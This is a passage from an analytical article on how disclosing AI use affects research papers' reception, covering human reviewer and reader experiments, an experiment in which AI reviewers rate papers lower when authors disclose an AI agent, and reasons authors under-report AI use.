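None of the differences was statistically significant, so starting from AI text did not noticeably hurt an abstract's chances. But nobody told the reviewers about the AI use, so this does not show that they are indifferent to it. Reviewers who suspected AI also had a financial reason to ignore the suspicion, because Hazra and colleagues paid an $8 bonus for scores close to the median of the three reviewers. A reviewer who alone gave a harsh score would have lost the bonus.

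The editors' judgments are better evidence of the effect of labels, because some editors knew their draft came from AI and others had the same drafts without knowing. Those who knew found the draft slightly less readable (p = 0.06) and thought it slightly less likely to pass (p = 0.08). These small differences could be due to chance, but both are in the direction expected from a penalty for AI use.

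The editors did not rewrite AI text more heavily when they knew its source. They changed 211 characters on average when they knew it was AI-generated and 245 when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing the source had a clearer effect on human text, where they changed 248 characters if they knew a person had written it and 310 if they did not. The editors seem to have been reluctant to alter a colleague's words, out of a respect they did not extend to the AI drafts.

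The reviewers also had an easy task because they were comparing two abstracts of research that had already passed peer review. They did not need to ask whether the experiments were sound or whether the authors had checked their citations.

### Scores at real conferences

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analyses more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It mainly examines whether reviewers who use AI favour papers that use it, but its data also show how reviews without detected AI text treated such papers.

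Sharma and colleagues used the mix of words in each paper to estimate how much of it a language model wrote, since models use some words more often than people do. They counted a paper as AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. Only 3.31% of papers at the latest ICLR in their data exceeded that threshold, so the method identifies heavy use of AI and leaves most papers with light AI editing in the comparison group. The table shows the average scores that human reviewers gave at ICLR in 2024 and 2025.

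| Score | No AI text detected in the paper | AI text detected |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating (1 to 10) | 5.12 | 4.15 |
| Presentation (1 to 4) | 2.61 | 2.30 |
| Contribution (1 to 4) | 2.35 | 2.04 |
| Soundness (1 to 4) | 2.59 | 2.23 |

Papers with AI text scored nearly a point lower overall. Their soundness scores fell slightly more than their presentation scores, which suggests that reviewers disliked more than the prose.

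Sharma and colleagues used the rating from one human review of each paper as a measure of its quality, then compared the scores in the remaining human reviews. Among papers that the first reviewer rated 3 or lower, the other reviewers scored those with AI text about one point lower than those without. Among papers rated 8 or higher, the gap was close to zero. Sharma and colleagues write that human reviewers penalise weak AI-assisted papers but show no bias against strong ones.

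That goes further than the data allow, because nobody assigned AI use at random. At least three things could produce the lower scores:

- Inexperienced authors may use AI more and also write weaker papers for unrelated reasons, as Sharma and colleagues point out.
- Heavy AI use may make a paper worse, for instance by covering gaps in the argument with vague prose, in which case the reviewers were right to deduct points.
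- Reviewers may have suspected AI and marked the paper down for it. *LLM or Human?* cites a survey by Hadan and colleagues in which peer reviewers found text less credible when they suspected AI, though they often guessed wrong.

Only the last of these is an AI-use penalty. Sorting the papers by the set-aside review does not isolate it, because one review is a rough measure of quality. Suppose two papers each got a 3 in that review, and only one contains AI text. Papers without AI text average 5.12, so a 3 is unusually low for them and probably reflects a harsh reviewer as well as a weak paper. Papers with AI text average 4.15, so a 3 is less surprising, and the other reviewers' scores will tend to be closer to it. The other reviewers will therefore tend to score the paper without AI text higher, even if they don't penalize AI use.

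Under simple assumptions, the expected size of this gap is (1 − r) times the original difference of 0.97 points, where r is the correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same paper. If r were 0.4, a value invented for illustration, the gap would be about 0.6 points. The result is the same whether the 0.97 points come from weaker papers or from reviewers who dislike AI, because the set-aside reviewer would share that dislike. The lowest group also combines ratings of 1 and 3, and the papers with AI text may have received more of the 1s.

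Sharma and colleagues found almost no gap among the strong papers, although this reasoning predicts a similar one there. That group contained only 29 papers with AI text, so the estimate is imprecise. Strong authors may also check and rewrite AI text more carefully, while leaving enough of its vocabulary for the software to detect. Or reviewers may really have treated strong papers differently. When a paper's evidence is convincing, a reviewer has less need to guess how careful the authors were, so a suspicion of AI should matter less than it would for a weak paper.

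Accepted papers had almost the same average rating with AI text (6.48) as without it (6.47). This is poor evidence of fair treatment, because acceptance depends heavily on the ratings. A paper that lost a point over its AI text would often have been rejected, and so would be missing from the comparison.

### Research summaries for a wider audience

Many people who use research never read the paper. *Man vs. machine* (Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on blog posts about food-policy research, with 366 readers in 11 African and Asian countries. Most of the readers came through the International Food Policy Research Institute's mailing lists and social media, and more than 80% had at least a master's degree.

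The researchers varied the actual author and the stated author separately. Some readers got a post written by the institute's researchers, and others got one that ChatGPT had written from the same kind of paper. Half of each group read that researchers had written the post, and the other half read that researchers had generated it with AI, then reviewed and edited it. Some readers therefore received a false account, which the researchers corrected afterwards. This design can separate readers' reactions to AI writing from their reactions to the label.

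The label had no significant effect on ratings of human-written posts. When readers believed that a person had written the post, they rated AI text 5% to 6% lower than human text. The truthful AI label offset this difference, though both effects are uncertain (p < 0.1). Human-written posts with a truthful label still had the highest average rating, followed by AI posts with a truthful label. AI posts attributed to people had the lowest.

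Keenan and colleagues think that readers dislike being unsure who wrote something, and that disclosure removes the doubt. Readers may also have noticed that a post supposedly by researchers sounded like a chatbot. They also gave the undisclosed AI posts lower marks for visual presentation, which was the same in both kinds of post, so whatever put them off affected more than their opinion of the writing.

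Neither a post's actual author nor its label significantly changed how likely readers were to share it, look up the studies or contact the researchers. These actions matter more than ratings to an institute that wants people to use its findings. But readers reported only what they intended to do, and the experiment ran from October 2023 to March 2024, when only 60% of them had ever used AI. Among those who had never used it, the AI label lowered ratings of human-written posts by about half a point out of four. The same label raised their ratings of posts that AI had written, so a general dislike of AI cannot explain their reaction.

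An experiment with Russian students had a much more negative result. Matveev and Matveeva (2026), in *Authorship Attribution and Trust in AI-Generated Scientific Texts*, showed 183 people the same short AI-written text about superconductors. Trust averaged 5.6 out of 7 without a label, 4.1 with the label "AI-generated" and 5.4 with "AI-generated, human-edited". Willingness to use or share the information followed the same pattern.

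A drop of 1.5 points would be one of the largest in this literature, but some of the paper's statistics contradict each other, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. For example, the paper gives two different sets of test results for the same quiz scores and describes the fall from 5.6 to 4.1 as a halving of trust. The students understood the text equally well under every label, but they saw the label only after reading, so it could not have made them read less carefully. Readers of the CDC's health messages, who saw the label from the start, learned slightly less.

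The two experiments disagree less than they seem to. The food-policy readers learned that researchers had checked the AI's work, and so did the students who saw "human-edited". Only the bare label "AI-generated" did serious damage, which fits Altay and Gilardi's finding that such labels hurt mainly when people assume that AI did everything. Schilke and Reimann found that mentioning human review did not restore trust, but their participants were deciding whether to trust a person. Knowing that somebody has checked the text is more useful for the students' task, which was deciding whether to trust a paragraph about superconductors.

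### What referees think of the author

None of these studies asked readers how competent they thought the authors were, so there is hardly any direct evidence of a competence penalty for researchers. There are anecdotes, such as one in The Philosophers' Cocoon's *How reviewers think about (journal-permitted and) declared AI usage* (2025). A philosopher who is not a native English speaker had declared using AI to polish a manuscript, and asked whether referees would now think the author less competent.

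One anonymous referee said that a declaration of AI help would leave them "slightly negatively disposed towards the manuscript" and that they would rather read awkward phrasing than prose smoothed by AI. Another commenter thought it ridiculous to require disclosure of help that a PhD supervisor could give, since nobody discloses a supervisor's help. A third, who is not a native speaker, argued that phrasing ideas and arranging arguments are a large part of what analytic philosophers are good at. Once AI starts to reorganise a draft, readers can't tell how much of that skill is the author's.

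We can't infer what referees in general think from a few people who chose to comment, but the third commenter's argument is a reason to expect differences between fields. In machine learning, the prose mostly reports a result obtained in some other way, so researchers lose little credit for having AI polish an abstract. In philosophy, the prose may be most of the work, so AI help with it is closer to help with the core of the task, the kind of help that cost workers the most in Kim and colleagues' pay experiments.

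Much of the reputational damage may come after peer review. At conferences such as ICLR and ICML, reviewers do not know who wrote a paper, so a reviewer who thinks less of its authors can lower the score but cannot connect that opinion to particular people. If the paper is published, its AI-use statement usually appears under the authors' names, where colleagues, hiring committees and future collaborators can read it.

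### When the result can be checked

Readers can judge a result separately from its authors, and the clearest example is a mathematical proof. In November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Roughly, the theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's research system, using a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

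In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, wrote that the proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument. Human experts have also gone through the proof and understood it. A mathematician who considers AI users lazy or careless therefore has no reason to doubt the theorem or value it less.

A few years ago, solving such a problem would have been strong evidence of mathematical talent. Here the system's ability is enough to explain the proof, so by the logic of discounting, observers learn little about how good the company staff who published it are at mathematics. They can still credit the staff for building the system and choosing a problem it could solve, which take different skills.

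Suppose a mathematician had published the same proof under her own name without mentioning AI. The Lean certificate would have been just as valid, but her colleagues would have overestimated her talent. If they had later found out, the theorem would still have been proved, but they would have thought less of her ability and probably of her honesty. Checking can protect a result from the AI-use penalty, but the author still has the same reason not to disclose that she used AI.

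Software can't check the results of most research papers the way Lean checks a proof. A reader of a clinical trial or a survey has to trust that the authors collected the data as described and noticed any mistakes the AI made, so a reader who thinks less of the authors may also doubt the result. Authors can reduce this reliance on trust by publishing their data and code, but only if someone checks them.

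## How AI reviewers react to a paper's AI-use statement

Authors write AI-use statements for people, but AI systems now read many of them too. Leysen and colleagues tested whether such a statement changes the rating a paper gets from AI reviewers, which are AI systems that read and rate papers. No one has yet tested this with human reviewers.

In autumn 2025, the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence added a clearly labelled AI review, without a score, to the human reviews of all 22,977 papers in its main review process. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the whole batch took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper. In a survey of reviewers and other committee members, only 13.8% of respondents said an AI review had changed their view of a paper. AAAI is continuing the AI reviews for its 2027 conference, again without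 scores, and people still make all the decisions.

Individual reviewers also use AI, sometimes against the rules, and a reviewer who gives a chatbot the whole paper also gives it the AI-use statement. In a survey reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 22.5% of the reviewers whom ICML had forbidden to use language models said they had used one anyway. Among those allowed limited help, 36.5% reported at least one prohibited use. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits some AI help if reviewers disclose it and submit their own unassisted assessment. NeurIPS designed a 2026 experiment that offers some reviewers a language model inside the reviewing system. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) reports that leading economics journals have adopted an AI service, Refine.ink, to check papers before publication.

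### Changing only the statement

Leysen and colleagues randomly sampled 160 ICLR 2027 submissions. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a section on AI use, so the researchers could keep each paper's heading and replace only the text below it. They dropped ten papers whose original section was too short to fit the longest replacement, which left 150.

They also read all 160 original statements. One mentioned AI only as part of the paper's method, and they sorted the other 159 into levels by the most substantial use of AI each described. They then wrote one statement for each level, closely based on real ones, and added one for each extreme.

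| Level | Real statements | What AI did, according to the experimental statement |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | Nothing |
| Writing | 61 | Checked grammar and polished the text |
| Code | 37 | Wrote and reorganised the experimental code, and edited the text |
| Research help | 37 | Gave feedback on the design, implemented methods, helped analyse and interpret the results, and edited the text |
| Agent | 24 | Planned and ran the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text, while the authors reviewed each step |
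| AI author | 0 | Everything, including the research ideas |

Many real statements were vague. "Assist with writing this paper" could mean correcting commas or drafting every page. Leysen and colleagues counted such statements as the lowest level of AI use they could mean, so AI may have done more than the counts suggest. Their own AI-use statement is also vague, since they write that Claude "helped design the experiments" without saying how much of the design came from Claude.

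Five of the six AI reviewers were language models: Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon. The sixth, Jev, is a decision model, which gives a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Reviewers chose one of six overall ratings, from 0 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept) in steps of two. Leysen and colleagues asked the language models for only a rating in some runs and for a written review followed by a rating in others. Each reviewer rated each of its assigned versions twice, for a total of 23,652 reviews.

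### The penalty at each level

The table shows the average change in rating compared with the same papers under the "No AI" statement. The language models' results come from the runs that asked for a rating alone, and Jev's are based on the rating to which the model gave the highest probability. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. To save money, Leysen and colleagues did not give Sonnet and Argon the code and research help statements.

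| AI reviewer | Writing | Code | Research help | Agent | AI author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.11* | −2.42* |
| Haiku | +0.03 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.45* |
| Sonnet | −0.05 | – | – | −0.19* | −0.37* |
| Flash | +0.07 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.14 | −4.12* |
| Pro | −0.03 | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.42* |
| Argon | −0.06 | – | – | −0.48* | −0.52* |

Stating that AI helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any reviewer's ratings. The 95% confidence intervals extended at most 0.21 points below zero, so a large average penalty is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

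The penalty appears when AI plans and runs the experiments, much as the pay cut in Kim and colleagues' studies depended largely on who controlled the core of the task. But the AI-use statements differ in more than who did the core work. For example, in the research help statement the authors say they "reviewed and verified" the AI's work, while in the agent statement they say only that they reviewed it.

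Three reviewers rated papers significantly lower with the agent statement. When the language models wrote a review first, the drop was 0.32 points for Argon and 0.13 for Sonnet, smaller than in the table but still significant. When asked only for a rating, Argon lowered its average rating for 44 papers, raised it for 8 and left 95 unchanged. (Google's safety filter blocked its reviews of three other papers.) The possible ratings are two points apart and each average covers two reviews, so any paper whose average fell lost at least one point. Most authors would therefore lose nothing by disclosing an agent to Argon, but some would lose much more than half a point.

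Argon lowered its ratings almost as much for the agent statement as for the AI author statement. Flash's ratings barely changed for the agent statement, but its average fell by 4.12 points, from about "accept" to "borderline reject", when AI had supposedly done everything. The drop was only 0.51 points when Flash wrote a review first. Perhaps writing about a paper's strengths and weaknesses gives a model more to base its rating on than one striking sentence. Leysen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and Pro's penalty for an AI author was slightly larger when it wrote a review first.

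The AI author statement served mainly to check that the reviewers responded to the section at all. It is also the only AI-use statement in which the authors don't take responsibility for the paper, so some of the drop may be because no one vouches for the work.

### Does it matter which AI the authors name?

Leysen and colleagues also tested versions of the agent statement that named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Naming ChatGPT usually lowered ratings the most. Flash's rating, for instance, fell by 0.27 points for ChatGPT, 0.19 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini, though only the drop for ChatGPT was significant.

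*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that language models often score a text higher when told it is their own and lower when told it came from another model, whoever wrote it. The ICLR papers show no clear sign of such favouritism. Haiku, an Anthropic model, was mildest towards Claude, but so was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

None of the six reviewers was an OpenAI model, but Popov's experiment included one, GPT-6.1 Sol, along with Sonnet and Argon. He asked each model to rate the writing in four documents he had written without AI, and changed only the filename, for example to "Document_from_ChatGPT". Compared with a neutral filename or his own first name, an AI model's name lowered Sol's scores by 0.09 points out of 10 and Argon's by 0.20, but raised Sonnet's by 0.12. In a second experiment with 90 AI-written texts, all three models scored texts with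 an AI name in the filename about 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than texts with a human name.

The effect also varied by document. Sonnet's scores fell by 0.15 points for one of Popov's documents and rose by 0.23 for another. An average near zero can therefore include real changes for individual texts that cancel out. The same could be true of the small averages for writing, code and research help in the ICLR experiment.

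Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, had two older models, as well as people, rate their news article. The disclosure line lowered the models' ratings by 0.11 and 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, and the models also reacted to the supposed author's race or gender. Leysen and colleagues found no penalty for assistance, but they used newer models and full research papers, which give a reviewer much more to judge.

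### From a lower rating to a rejection

A lower rating harms an author mainly if it leads to rejection, so Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer rates all 150 papers and the organisers accept the top 27.4% (about 41 papers), ICLR's acceptance rate in 2026. All the papers started with the "No AI" statement. The researchers then switched one accepted paper at a time to the agent statement, left the others unchanged, and checked whether that paper would still be accepted.

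Some accepted papers would lose their place even if nothing in them changed, because the reviewers were inconsistent. A second review gave a different rating in 5% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and the type of run. There are also only six possible ratings, so many papers tie at the cut-off and a random draw decides between them. To measure how many papers would lose their place for these reasons alone, Leysen and colleagues judged each accepted paper again using its second "No AI" review. They counted only the rejections above that number as an effect of the agent statement.

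For ratings that a reviewer could enter on the form, the statistically significant increases in the rejection rate ranged from 8 to 18 percentage points. The increase was 13 points for Jev. Without a written review, it was 16 points for Argon and 18 for Sonnet, and after a written review Argon's fell to 8. Among 41 accepted papers, about three to seven more would be rejected if each were the only one to disclose an agent. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 7 to 33 points for Sonnet's 18-point increase.

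Sonnet's average penalty was less than half Argon's, yet it led to at least as many extra rejections. The number of rejections depends on both the size of the penalty and how many papers are close to the cut-off. Suppose a conference has room for three of six papers, and disclosing the use of an agent lowers a paper's score by a quarter of a point.

| Paper | Rating | Rating if only this paper discloses | Accepted without disclosure? | Accepted with disclosure? |
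|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.9 | 8.65 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 8.6 | 8.35 | Yes | No |
| C | 8.5 | 8.25 | Yes | No |
| D | 8.4 | 8.15 | No | No |
| E | 8.2 | 7.95 | No | No |
| F | 6.8 | 6.55 | No | No |

The penalty is only 2.5% of the scale, but paper D is so close behind that two of the three accepted papers would lose their place by disclosing. If all six disclosed and lost the same quarter of a point, the ranking would not change. In the ICLR experiment, some papers lost more than others, so rankings could change even if everyone disclosed.

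If the reviewer has to round to the nearest even number, papers A to E all get an 8, with or without the small penalty. A coarse scale hides small biases, but it also hides small differences in quality, so five papers now tie for three places and chance decides which of them get in.

Jev's answers provide both a most likely rating and an expected rating, which is the average weighted by Jev's probabilities. Suppose Jev gives a paper a 20% chance of a 10, a 60% chance of an 8 and a 20% chance of a 6. Both ratings are then 8. If the agent statement changes the chances to 10%, 55% and 35%, the most likely rating is still 8, but the expected rating falls to 7.5.

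Jev's expected rating fell for 144 of the 150 papers, by 0.44 points on average. The expected ratings took 111 different values, so ties were rare, and many accepted papers were only just above the cut-off. When Leysen and colleagues ranked the papers by expected rating, the agent statement raised the rejection rate by 77 percentage points, compared with 13 when they used the most likely rating from the same reviews. The 77-point increase is hypothetical because ICLR's form doesn't allow ratings between the listed scores. A conference that averaged many AI ratings, or asked for a score out of 100, would come closer to that increase.

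### How far the results apply

The study is preliminary, and it tested only one wording per level of AI use, apart from the versions that named a model. The agent statement was plainer than most real ones, in which authors usually write that AI "assisted" and mention one or two tasks. A softer description might draw a smaller penalty. The language models also did little or no reasoning before most of their ratings, and more reasoning could make the penalty smaller or larger.

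The simulated rejections probably exaggerate the current risk at real conferences, where several human reviewers and an area chair, who oversees a group of papers, have a say in the decision. AAAI's AI reviews also don't include a rating that could push a paper below a cut-off. A penalty could still affect a decision if reviewers ask a chatbot what score to give and copy its answer.

Leysen and colleagues did not give the same papers to human reviewers, so their results don't show whether AI is more or less biased than people. Human decisions are inconsistent too. Leysen and colleagues cite a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently reviewed 882 submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

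A reviewer may have good reason to doubt experiments that an AI planned and ran. Leysen and colleagues argue that the reviewer should then examine the evidence, code and data, and that nobody should mark a paper down because a master's student collected the data. The comparison is imperfect, since an AI agent may make different mistakes and a reviewer can't always check for them. But the AI reviewers lowered their ratings without checking the code or data, even though the authors had supposedly reviewed every step.

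Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences keep requiring AI-use statements but consider withholding them from AI reviewers. Li wants reviewer guidelines to forbid penalising disclosed AI use unless the reviewer names a specific concern about the work. Organisers could put the same rule in an AI reviewer's instructions, though Leysen and colleagues did not test whether that would work. They recommend that conferences test any AI reviewer on the decisions it will make. Comparing two statements on 150 papers, with two reviews of each version, would cost about $35 at the study's average price of 5.8 cents per review.

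## Why few researchers disclose AI use

An AI-use statement can lower a paper's rating, and most journal authors don't write one. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, classified the rules of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025 and found that about 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI. Almost all of these policies allowed AI but required authors to disclose it. He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for disclosures of AI writing help, and found 76.

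Disclosure rose from 0.01% of papers in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but He and Bu estimate that about 40 papers in that quarter showed signs of AI writing for each one whose authors disclosed it. AI writing grew about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in journals without one.

### Estimating AI use from word counts

Like Sharma and colleagues' analysis of conference papers, the estimate relies on words that language models favour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word appears in 1% of abstracts written by people before ChatGPT and in 11% of abstracts written by a language model. If it appears in 2.7% of this year's abstracts, a mix of 83% human and 17% AI abstracts would fit (0.83 × 1% + 0.17 × 11% = 2.7%). A single word can become fashionable for other reasons, so the method uses many words and finds the mix that best fits all the counts. Figures from He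 and Bu imply an AI share of about 17% in early 2025 (40 times 0.43%).

This method estimates AI use across a large group of papers but cannot show which ones used it. The estimate will be too high if researchers have picked up a chatbot's vocabulary from reading its output, and too low if AI users delete the telltale words. He and Bu warn that formulaic technical prose can also look like AI text. Using AI to write code or suggest a hypothesis leaves no trace in the paper's wording.

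Word counts also can't distinguish a paper that a chatbot polished from one it drafted. Some journals don't ask authors to disclose polishing, so some authors who disclosed nothing were following the rules.

The number of disclosures is probably too low as well. He and Bu counted those in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* asks for a separate declaration, which their count could have missed. In *Emerging conventions in GenAI disclosure*, Moorhouse, Nejadghanbar and colleagues included these declarations and found that 2.8% of 3,384 applied linguistics articles published between September 2024 and August 2025 declared AI use. If that rate held for all journals, the ratio would still be large, at about six to one instead of 40 to one.

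Oxford University Press avoided the problem of detection by asking researchers directly. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) reports that nearly half of journal authors do not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use. The word counts suggest a much higher rate of nondisclosure. Habits may have changed by September 2026, but authors who hide AI use from a journal may also hide it from its publisher.

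### Where most authors do disclose

Disclosure is much more common at computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi's *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* reports that 64% of ICLR's 2026 submissions included a disclosure statement. The paper also covers papers accepted at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. Leysen and colleagues examined a sample of 160 ICLR submissions from the following year, when the disclosure section became compulsory.

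| Papers | Year | Share with disclosed AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Leading journals in many fields | Early 2025 | 0.43% |
| Applied linguistics journals | 2024–25 | 2.8% |
| Accepted at EMNLP | 2025 | 40% |
| Submitted to ICLR | 2026 | 64% |
| Submitted to ICLR, section compulsory | 2027 | 99% (159 of 160) |

Computer scientists may use AI more and mind it less, but their conferences also make disclosure easier. EMNLP authors fill in a checklist, and ICLR encouraged a separate disclosure section in 2026. For 2027, ICLR does not count the section towards the page limit, supplies example text, and asks for some of the same information in the submission form. Authors must disclose AI help with tasks such as designing experiments, proposing hypotheses, writing proofs and interpreting results. Disclosure is only recommended for editing, literature searches and drafting.

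The content of the statements changed too. In 2026, 96.5% of ICLR's statements mentioned editing and only 16.1% mentioned code. In the 2027 sample, 98 of the 159 statements reported more than writing help. AI could do much more research by then, so part of the change must reflect a real change in how authors used it. The new list of tasks probably also prompted authors to mention uses they would otherwise have left out.

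No submission in the 2027 sample reported using no AI, though the true share of such papers could be as high as about 2%.

### Is stigma the reason?

Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) presented He and Bu's result as possible evidence of fear. He and Bu suggest that authors worry about bias in peer review and harm to their reputation, but also that authors don't know the rules or can't tell what the rules cover. They studied papers and policies, not motives, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

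Unclear rules are a strong alternative to fear of reputational harm as an explanation for why few researchers disclose AI use. The publisher PLOS doesn't require an author to disclose that she asked a chatbot to rephrase three paragraphs for clarity, according to Manusights' *PLOS ONE AI Policy*. Elsevier exempts basic checks of grammar and spelling from disclosure, but not substantive changes to sentence structure. The *American Journal of Political Science* requires authors to disclose any AI tool they used to prepare the manuscript, both in the paper and in a questionnaire, as Reiter and Berinsky (2026) explain in *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*. An author who moves her paper from one journal to another can therefore break a disclosure rule without changing how she used AI.

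People can interpret even a single conference's disclosure rule differently. According to an ICLR blog post about its 2026 policy, authors who use a language model must disclose it, but Li reads the policy as requiring disclosure only when the model played a "significant role". Academica's *Researchers split on AI use in academic writing* summarises a *Nature* survey of more than 5,000 researchers, which found widespread uncertainty about which uses require disclosure.

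Authors may also think that AI help is too ordinary to mention. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure was for 21 tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data averaged 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while editing for readability averaged below 2.5. Many journal authors who don't disclose AI editing may likewise see little need to. *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues, 2025) argues that the original reasons for requiring disclosure of writing help fit current practice less and less.

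At ICLR in 2026, authors who wrote a statement about their AI use mostly reported editing. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that authors leave out whatever seems ordinary, because they would then have left out editing and reported the research help.

Effort and forgetting seem weaker causes. A disclosure statement takes a few minutes to write, though some authors apparently avoid even that, since the same text appeared in 95 ICLR submissions and a detector flagged it as AI-generated. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who had worked with AI often misremembered, only a week later, which ideas and sentences were their own, and a paper can take a year. But an author who has forgotten which sentences came from a chatbot will usually remember having used one, so forgetting explains incomplete statements better than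 missing ones.

### The evidence for fear

A survey of students offers some evidence that people under-report AI use to look good. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. According to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*, about 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. If the students were a fair sample and judged their peers correctly, the two figures should match. Kale told The Hechinger Report that students worry about looking incapable or dishonest to their peers.

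The 30-point gap is an upper limit on under-reporting, provided that students don't underestimate how many of their peers use AI. They may well overestimate it, because a friend who uses a chatbot is more memorable than one who doesn't. If the true rate were 75%, half the gap would come from concealment and half from overestimating peers' use. Ling and colleagues asked students to explain the gap, and the students mostly mentioned shame and looking incompetent. Those answers show what students find plausible, but not necessarily what caused the gap.

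*Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) asked 180 users of language models whether they had ever hidden their use, and 62% said they had. The 125 cases they described involved eight kinds of reasons for hiding it.

The wording of disclosure statements may be the best evidence of fear among researchers. Almost half of ICLR's 2026 statements listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI, a detail that the computer scientists in the survey considered the least necessary. Authors took responsibility for the work in only 23% of the statements, though 71% of the computer scientists wanted them to. Authors seem to have been answering an accusation they expected. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026), a trainer who has taught more than 30,000 researchers across Europe says they often confess to using AI more than they like to admit.

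Readers and writers also disagree about when disclosure matters. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked 727 people to consider short scenarios as either a reader or a writer. Readers were more likely than writers to consider disclosure necessary. When the writer had let AI take the lead instead of steering it, readers wanted disclosure more, but writers thought it less necessary. The writer's effort made no significant difference.

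We would expect this pattern if writers protect their image, since letting AI lead is the most embarrassing thing to admit. But these were imagined cover letters, tutorials and stories, not research papers, and nobody had a real reputation at risk.

Unclear rules and a belief that editing doesn't count can probably explain most of the silence about language help, the most common kind of AI use. These explanations are less convincing when a chatbot designed the study. In a *Nature* survey that Li cites, 17% of mid-career researchers admitted having AI write a section of one of their papers without disclosing it, and 47% were willing to do so. Few of them can have thought that a whole section was too minor to disclose.

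### The author's calculation

Authors lose more trust when their AI use is exposed than when they disclose it, but they may never be exposed. Staying silent therefore loses them less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below D ÷ E, where D is the trust lost by disclosing and E is the trust lost through exposure.

Suppose we measure D and E in accepted papers, so that losing one paper counts as 1. D then includes a lower chance of acceptance and some loss of colleagues' respect. E can exceed 1, because an exposed author may lose both the paper and some of her reputation. According to Nair, in August 2025 the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines many journals follow, added undisclosed AI involvement to its grounds for retraction. The numbers below are invented, though 0.15 is within the range from Leysen and colleagues' simulation, in which disclosing an agent raised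 rejections by 8 to 18 percentage points.

| What AI did | D | E | Silence pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished the language | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Drafted much of the text | 0.04 | 1 | 4% |
| Ran the experiments | 0.15 | 1.5 | 10% |

If the chance of exposure is 1%, the author does better by staying silent in all three cases. At 5%, the author whose chatbot drafted the text does better by disclosing it, but the one whose AI agent ran the experiments still gains by hiding it. Her penalty for disclosing is so large that even the risk of losing the paper doesn't deter her, although readers most need to know about this kind of use.

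For most authors q is probably small. Word counts can't prove that a particular author used AI, and confidentiality rules limit how referees may check. BJPS (2026), the policy of a leading philosophy of science journal, forbids referees to share any part of a manuscript with AI, including the AI-text detector Pangram. But a published paper can be inspected for decades, and detectors may improve. A 0.5% chance of exposure each year adds up to about 5% over ten years.

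The calculation doesn't account for authors who dislike hiding things even when they are sure to get away with it. If hiding AI use bothers the author who had AI draft her text as much as losing 0.05 of a paper would, she will disclose even when q is zero. ICLR did little to enforce its 2026 rule, yet almost two-thirds of submissions had a statement, so either D was very small for those authors or many of them cared about honesty.

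How much disclosing AI use hurts an author's reputation also depends on what other authors do. When one author in 40 discloses, she stands out, and readers may wonder why she needed help. Readers learn almost nothing about her from a statement that AI edited the text when nearly everyone includes one. Disclosure can therefore stay rare in a field because nobody wants to go first, even if most researchers would be happy to disclose together.

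### Why honesty doesn't spread by itself

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed an argument, known as unravelling, that people should end up disclosing information even when no rule requires it. Suppose five people are selling used cars worth $10,000, $8,000, $6,000, $4,000 and $2,000. Each can prove her car's value with a free inspection report, and buyers know this.

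1. If nobody shows a report, buyers offer the average, $6,000. The owners of the two best cars can get more, so they show theirs.
2. The remaining cars are worth $4,000 on average, so the owner of the $6,000 car now shows her report.
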